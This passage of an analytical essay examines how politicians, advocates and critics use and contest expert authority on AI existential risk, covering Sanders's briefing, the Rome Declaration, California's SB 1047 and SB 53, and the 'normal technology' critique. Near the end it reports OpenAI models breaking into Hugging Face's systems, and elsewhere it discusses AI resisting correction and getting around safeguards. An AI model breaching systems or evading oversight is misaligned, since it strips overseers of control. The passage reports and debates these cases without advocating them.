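Lawyers have also adopted the vocabulary of AI risk. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Besides financial penalties, they asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The alleged harms and the risk from self-improving models are somewhat related, since both involve a developer failing to make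 AI behave as intended. But a chatbot can coach someone to self-harm without improving itself, so the order would do little for the people in the states' examples.

### Bringing the expert into the room

Sanders has also tried recruiting experts. He announced a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He described the three as "some of the leading experts in the world". No company was due to send a speaker, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

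Unlike an expert quoted in a bill, one who is present can say which demands they support and correct a senator who gets their view wrong. Cotra's expertise also suited the meeting unusually well, because recent events at OpenAI were part of the reason for it. The main weakness of recruitment is that the host chooses the guests. Senators who heard only these three would learn why some experts are worried but not that LeCun and many other researchers disagree.

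In a Senate speech after the November midterm elections, Sanders said that he was "not an expert" but listened to experts, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). He admitted that their fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is a fair way to use testimony, because he acknowledges that the experts could be wrong.

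### Nobel laureates and economists

Two statements from the same week of July 2026 show how much it matters whose expertise a text requires. The first, "We Must Act Now", is a short open letter about AI and the economy, released on 13 July. Over a dozen Nobel laureates signed the second, the Rome Declaration of 16 July, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026).

The Rome Declaration came out of a three-day conference at the Pope's summer residence. More than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that participants wanted to prevent fully automated AI self-improvement unless there are means to monitor and halt it. They also wanted a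 treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and called on countries to stop the nuclear arms race and resume disarmament negotiations.

The treaty is the demand that makes the best use of the mix of expertise. AI researchers know how AI systems fail, nuclear specialists know how a launch decision works, and neither group could judge the danger alone. The other two demands each rely mainly on one group. A Nobel laureate in medicine has no special insight into any of the three. The laureates contributed fame, and the peace prize winners perhaps moral authority as well.

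The physics laureate Brian Schmidt said that bringing the groups together had "clarified the risk". Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point but said its value depends on whether governments turn it into rules.

"We Must Act Now" resembles the AI scientists' letters in form, with a short text, an urgent title and a long list of eminent names. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab organised it, and more than 200 people signed, including 16 Nobel laureates. The text quoted by Sunil (2026) in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* is mostly about economics, so economists can endorse it without borrowing anyone's standing. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards.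 It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and build institutions to steer them.

The economists do need the AI experts' standing for the first sentence of their statement, that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". Bengio and LeCun both signed, and they are much better placed than a labour economist to judge that claim. LeCun could sign without changing his mind about extinction, because the economic argument requires only the first of the four steps in the argument for extinction risk.

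Even experts in the relevant field can disagree. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists about AI and jobs, according to a Platformer article quoted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The letter is compatible with all of these views because it uses the word "could", but a politician who cites it as proof that economists expect mass unemployment would be wrong.

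### What each side gains and risks

AI risk experts have standing, but few voters treat their subject as a priority. Opponents of data centres do have voter support. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Giella reports that voters passed 46 of the 47 measures restricting data centres in the November midterms. Campaigners usually complain about noise, water and electricity bills, which matter mainly to people who live nearby, but they can use the extinction argument to appeal to everyone else.

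Experts who lend their names can become associated with demands they never made. A reader of Sanders's bill might reasonably conclude that Hinton wants a moratorium on data centres, although the bill quotes him only on the probability of extinction. Experts may also lose conservative audiences. Concern that AI could end humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but not among conservatives. If Sanders becomes the best-known messenger, conservatives may see the warning as part of a left-wing programme. Bannon's and Beck's signatures on the declaration make this somewhat less likely.

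Groups that borrow the experts' standing also take risks. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by critics of the AI industry, mocked Sanders's "descent into doomerism" after he held a panel with Tegmark. Some people who agree with Sanders about billionaires and jobs think talk of extinction is nonsense. Relying on the extinction warning also makes it easier for companies to reply. If they could show that their systems were under control, they could claim to have answered their opponents, even though this would not lower electricity bills.

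### Borrowing in the other direction

AI risk advocates also borrow standing from other subjects. The Center for AI Safety's statement places extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war", two dangers that governments already spend heavily to prevent.

Comparing AI to nuclear war and pandemics is reasonable as a claim about scale, because if AI could kill as many people, it deserves similar attention at the same probability. But the comparison doesn't help show what that probability is. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and pandemics have killed many millions of people, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of that size. Experts and superforecasters also disagree far more about AI than about nuclear war, so the comparison can make the danger from AI look better established than it is.

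Comparisons with consumer safety have a similar appeal. The Pro-Human AI Declaration says companies should test chatbots before release, "like drugs". In his Senate speech, Sanders compared AI to unsafe toys and to restaurants that make their customers ill. The drug comparison suits existential risk better, because regulators require evidence of safety before anyone can buy a new medicine. Sanders was describing how governments respond after a toy or a meal has injured someone, which would be impossible after an extinction.

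The Future of Life Institute has also moved into child safety, a more popular cause than its own. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Its reputation comes from work on extreme risks, so Florida's parents have little reason to trust it on counselling unless it brings in people who know that subject.

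## How do opponents contest the authority of AI risk advocates?

When a politician cites Hinton, some opponents respond by citing an expert who disagrees with him. Others argue that the worried scientists are experts on the wrong subject, that they or their backers profit from alarm, or that the alarm draws attention away from harms AI already causes. A few dispute the argument itself rather than the people making it. These challenges would establish different things if they succeeded. For example, proof that a company head exaggerates for profit would not change the probability of extinction.

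### Rival experts and SB 1047

Experts took opposing sides on SB 1047, a bill that Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous abilities, take precautions and keep the ability to shut them down. According to Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), a company could have been liable if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards.

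Senator Scott Wiener cited experts' credentials from the start of his push for AI safety legislation. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development* calls Hinton and Bengio the two most cited machine learning researchers in the world and likens their Turing Awards to Nobel prizes. It also cites the AI Impacts finding that 70% of AI researchers want safety research prioritized more, although the survey included no questions about any law.

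On 7 August 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They wrote "as some of the experts who understand these systems most" that the risks were probable and significant enough to justify safety testing. Three of the four had the expertise for that claim. But all four also predicted that the bill wouldn't drive start-ups out of California, which is a question of economics and law, and Lessig was the only lawyer among them.

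Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the boom in neural networks, had come out against the bill the day before. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, gave three main reasons:

- It would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, and no developer can predict every use.
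- Its "kill switch" would put people off building on open models, which anyone can download and modify, because somebody might shut them down.
- Universities rely on open models, so academic research would suffer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is often scathing about AI companies' claims, replied that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms, not a prediction of every use. Bengio pointed out in Fortune that the "kill switch" rule required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their own control, an exception written for open models. A careful lay reader could check both points against the bill, and Bengio was right about the kill switch. Li's broader worry, that the threat of liability would make companies less willing to release open models, was harder to dismiss.

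Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, objected that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology instead of harmful applications. According to VentureBeat, LeCun said many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do.

Members of Congress also criticized California's AI bill. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two more California Democrats, told the Speaker of the State Assembly that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They cited 15 hearings, testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, and advice from congressional staff, including scientists and engineers.

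They also cited a statistical analysis that they said had "debunked" reports of new abilities emerging in language models. That analysis concerned whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how researchers score the tests. It has some bearing on how much warning people would get, but it doesn't show that later models will be harmless.

Opponents of climate policy used rival experts more crudely. The Global Warming Petition Project, which began in 1998, gathered more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees, very few of whom studied the climate. Anyone could see this weakness by checking the signatories' fields. The same check doesn't help with SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, because Li, Ng and LeCun, who opposed it, are as plainly experts on AI as Hinton and Bengio, who supported it.

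Sceptics also dispute how many experts share the advocates' concerns. Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, reported the Stanford researcher Chris Manning's view that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community did not share the worries of "loud" safety advocates. The AI Impacts survey a few months later only partly supported this, because most respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

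When a rival expert says the danger is small, that is evidence about whether the danger is real, just as Hinton's warning is. An expert's opposition to a bill is much weaker evidence. Li's article contains no argument that AI could not cause a catastrophe, so a reader who took her as an authority against existential risk would be attributing to her a claim she hadn't made.

### From the veto to SB 53

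The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, even though smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Wiener answered that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill and called any suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

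On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group of experts to advise the state, along with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), from the California Governor's Office, refers to "the world's leading experts" on generative AI. That description doesn't fit a former judge well, although a group that advises on laws needs somebody who understands them.

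| Politician | Authority cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Hinton and Bengio, as the most cited researchers in their field | To show that the danger justified a law |
| Pelosi | Li, as "California's top AI academic" | To oppose the bill |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Bender's testimony and their own expert staff | To show that the evidence was too weak |
| Newsom | Li, Cuéllar and Chayes | To develop an alternative after the veto |

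In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Li's group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) wrote that without safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, while noting that experts disagree about how likely this is. They rejected the idea that lawmakers should act only on harms that have already happened. In their view, good evidence includes modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave.

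The group drew on both sides. Bengio reviewed a draft, and so did Narayanan, who thinks probabilities of extinction are useless for policy. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote a paper that Lofgren and Eshoo had cited to show how unsettled AI safety was, helped write and edit the report. The group didn't endorse any bill, but it recommended "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish more about their safety practices and outsiders should be able to check them.

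Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and at first presented it as a way to protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. In July, after the report came out, he added transparency requirements, and Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law:

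- requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish a safety framework;
- sets up a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks;
- allows the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

SB 53 doesn't include SB 1047's liability for catastrophes or shutdown requirement. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes jointly said that SB 53 moved the state towards the principles in their report. Lofgren and Eshoo had said in 2024 that they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster, and SB 53 contains both.

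The rival experts never agreed on how dangerous AI is. They did not need to, because publishing a safety framework costs a company little compared with liability for a catastrophe, and people with very different estimates of the danger can accept a cheap precaution. It is unclear how much the experts' report influenced the outcome, since Newsom might have signed a weaker bill without it.

### Who counts as an expert?

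Some critics deny that the advocates are experts. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983, showed that scientists describe science differently depending on their goal, such as shutting out a rival or keeping politicians from interfering. People draw several such boundaries around AI risk.

Some opponents contest the authority of AI risk advocates by distinguishing safety research from science. Academic researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against SB 1047 that criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting", according to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service. LeCun similarly blamed the views of the bill's supporters on their "inexperience" and "naïveté".

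The criticism of forecasting has some merit. Bommasani and colleagues, many of them at the same universities, agree that the scientific foundations of modern AI are immature and that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation. But they conclude that governments should require companies to produce more evidence rather than wait. LeCun's remark was about an open letter by AI company employees that Hinton had endorsed. The remark may fit some of the younger employees, but Hinton is not inexperienced.

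Critics also question whether expertise in building AI extends to understanding society. Bareis and colleagues found that papers on existential risk seldom cover infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to examine how societies come to depend on AI, since any later loss of control would have to start from that dependence. This request is reasonable because the question extends beyond computer science, but it applies to sceptical computer scientists too. When LeCun says that people will keep AI under control, he is also predicting how companies and governments will behave.

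Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers from two academic databases, though they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and preprints. This excludes a lot of nonsense, but it may also exclude some of the best versions of the argument, so their finding that the literature is weak applies most clearly to the papers they read.

Some opponents also claim that the relevant experts are the people AI has already harmed. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes Harris to be asking "safety for whom?" and argues that talk of risk to all humanity hides the question of who gets hurt first. Wang also cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who has studied how automated social services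 harm poor people.

Someone who has lost benefits because of a faulty program often knows things about it that its programmers don't, such as how hard it is to appeal its decisions. Lawmakers should hear from such people when they decide what "safe" means and which harms to tackle first. Their experience is much less informative about systems that don't exist yet, so it can't show whether those systems might cause extinction.

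Advocates of AI safety also draw boundaries. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, divide critics into "skeptics", who accept that AI poses some risk but question its size, and "denialists", who dismiss it. They sort the critics' arguments by "type of mistaken thinking", which assumes that the arguments are mistaken. They promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they can't comment in good faith on whether any skeptic has ulterior motives.

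The word "denialist" also suggests a consensus like the one on climate change. AI researchers have no such consensus on existential risk, so it is odd to call the doubters among them denialists.

Boundary-work affects only whose word people should take. If a critic showed that safety researchers were not scientists, outsiders would have less reason to trust them, but the argument that capable machines might resist correction would be no weaker.

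### What do the speakers gain?

Many critics think AI company heads have a reason to exaggerate the risk, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'"

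The most developed version of the argument that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology. In 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning of extinction from AI, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

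Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe. When the leaders of AI companies warn that their products might kill everyone, they could be using a new sales strategy, but they could also be saying it because they believe it.

SB 1047 was a partial test of Kayser-Bril's account. The bill's supporters asked for binding rules against the catastrophes that company heads had warned about, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents. Their opposition fits the account quite well, since general warnings cost nothing and liability could cost a great deal, although a company that sincerely wanted regulation might still have disliked this bill. Anthropic fits less well, because it said after Wiener amended the bill that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

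Opponents also criticise advocates' ties to donors. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism (EA). Sharon Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), in Fortune, quotes Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissing a list of organisations that supported the bill as "EA just doing EA things." Metcalf's criticism of donor-funded fellowships in Congress concerns the same kind of influence.

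Donors do influence organisations, and a congressional office may not know who pays the adviser explaining AI to it. The charge of donor influence is much less convincing against individual scientists. Hinton has no AI company or donor to please. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* came from researchers who had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address" but still wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

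More than 100 current and former employees of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic urged Newsom to sign California's AI bill, VentureBeat reported. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) noted that OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI's current employees therefore took a risk by publicly disagreeing with their employer, which makes their support hard to see as marketing.

Opponents of the bill had interests too. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned hard against the bill. According to passages of the Jacobin article copied on Cabinets of Wisdom, neither Li's piece in Fortune nor the politicians who cited it mentioned this connection. On the other side, a note under Bengio's reply in Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange the reply.

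Li's investors don't make her wrong about open models, and Wiener's help doesn't make Bengio wrong about the kill switch. Readers could check the bill. When they can't check a claim, they have good reason to discount a speaker with an interest in it, but that only removes the speaker's warning as evidence. If every AI company head were lying about extinction for money, that would not be evidence that AI is safe, and an outsider should judge the risk by the remaining evidence.

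### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Bender calls talk of AI doom a "huge distraction" from discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Lofgren complained that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks. Ng argued that every hour regulators spend preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons is an hour they aren't spending on privacy or competition law.

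The distraction charge contains at least two claims: that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about present harms, and that institutions with limited time and money neglect those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how much various risks concerned them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

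The sample is large, and the result counts strongly against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes carefully says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The participants read a few headlines once, so the study can't show what effect years of such coverage would have.

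The experiments did not test the second claim. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another. Research budgets, newspaper pages and the time of a minister's staff are limited in the same way. Testing the claim would require legislative records, such as the number of bills and hours of hearings devoted to each kind of harm before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

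California is one case that doesn't support the charge that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harms. While lawmakers were debating SB 1047, they also passed bills on deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content, election advertising and health insurers' use of AI. Newsom signed 17 bills about generative AI in 30 days and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk. In his veto message, he cited the bills on "specific, known risks" as evidence that the state was already acting.

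That is a single state in a single year, and nobody knows whether the state would have passed more bills without SB 1047. Kayser-Bril's European example points the other way. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, repeated the extinction warning and some months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But this sequence doesn't show that the warning led to the push, since industry lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States could explain the push equally well.

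Even if talk of extinction did distract from other problems, that would be a reason to talk about it less or to give those problems more time, but it would have no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. Bareis and colleagues combine the two questions in the phrase "wishful worries", another scholar's term for problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. Whether existential risk fits that description depends on how plausible it is, so critics still have to answer the argument that AI could cause extinction.

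### AI as normal technology

Some critics respond directly to expert endorsements of AI risk. In 2023, Andrew Ng wrote that he respected Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, so he planned to talk to people who might explain it. He disagreed with the two men without questioning their competence or honesty.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can keep under control and that will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

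Part of their argument is that AI will spread slowly enough for society to notice problems and respond. After a better AI method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to be laid out differently. In hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

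Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends partly on what people connect it to. They argue that engineers can limit a system's access, monitor it and build in fail-safes, as they do with other dangerous machinery. A system that took instructions too literally would probably cause trouble in minor jobs first, and nobody would then put it in charge of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever be far better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

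If this is right, greater ability doesn't automatically bring greater power, so the first step of the argument for existential risk matters less than it seems to, and the third step is false. Hinton and Bengio could be wrong even if they are honest, independent and extremely knowledgeable.

One of the main replies from AI safety advocates is that slow adoption in hospitals doesn't slow down AI companies, which can use their own systems for research immediately. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier were worried about this kind of acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that even automated researchers would have to wait for experiments and real-world feedback, but it isn't clear how long that would delay them.

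The second reply is that safeguards may fail against a system that is looking for ways around them. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, and electric motors do nothing comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a security failure and that companies can prevent the next one with better security. The incident is consistent with both positions. Precautions that worked well on today's systems and then failed on more capable ones would help distinguish between the two views.

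The two sides can still agree on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make society more resilient and produce better evidence about AI, such as transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 provides for both. They oppose restricting who may develop powerful AI, because that would concentrate control of it among a few developers and leave everyone else exposed if those few failed. A prohibition on superintelligence would be worth that risk only if ordinary precautions were likely to fail.
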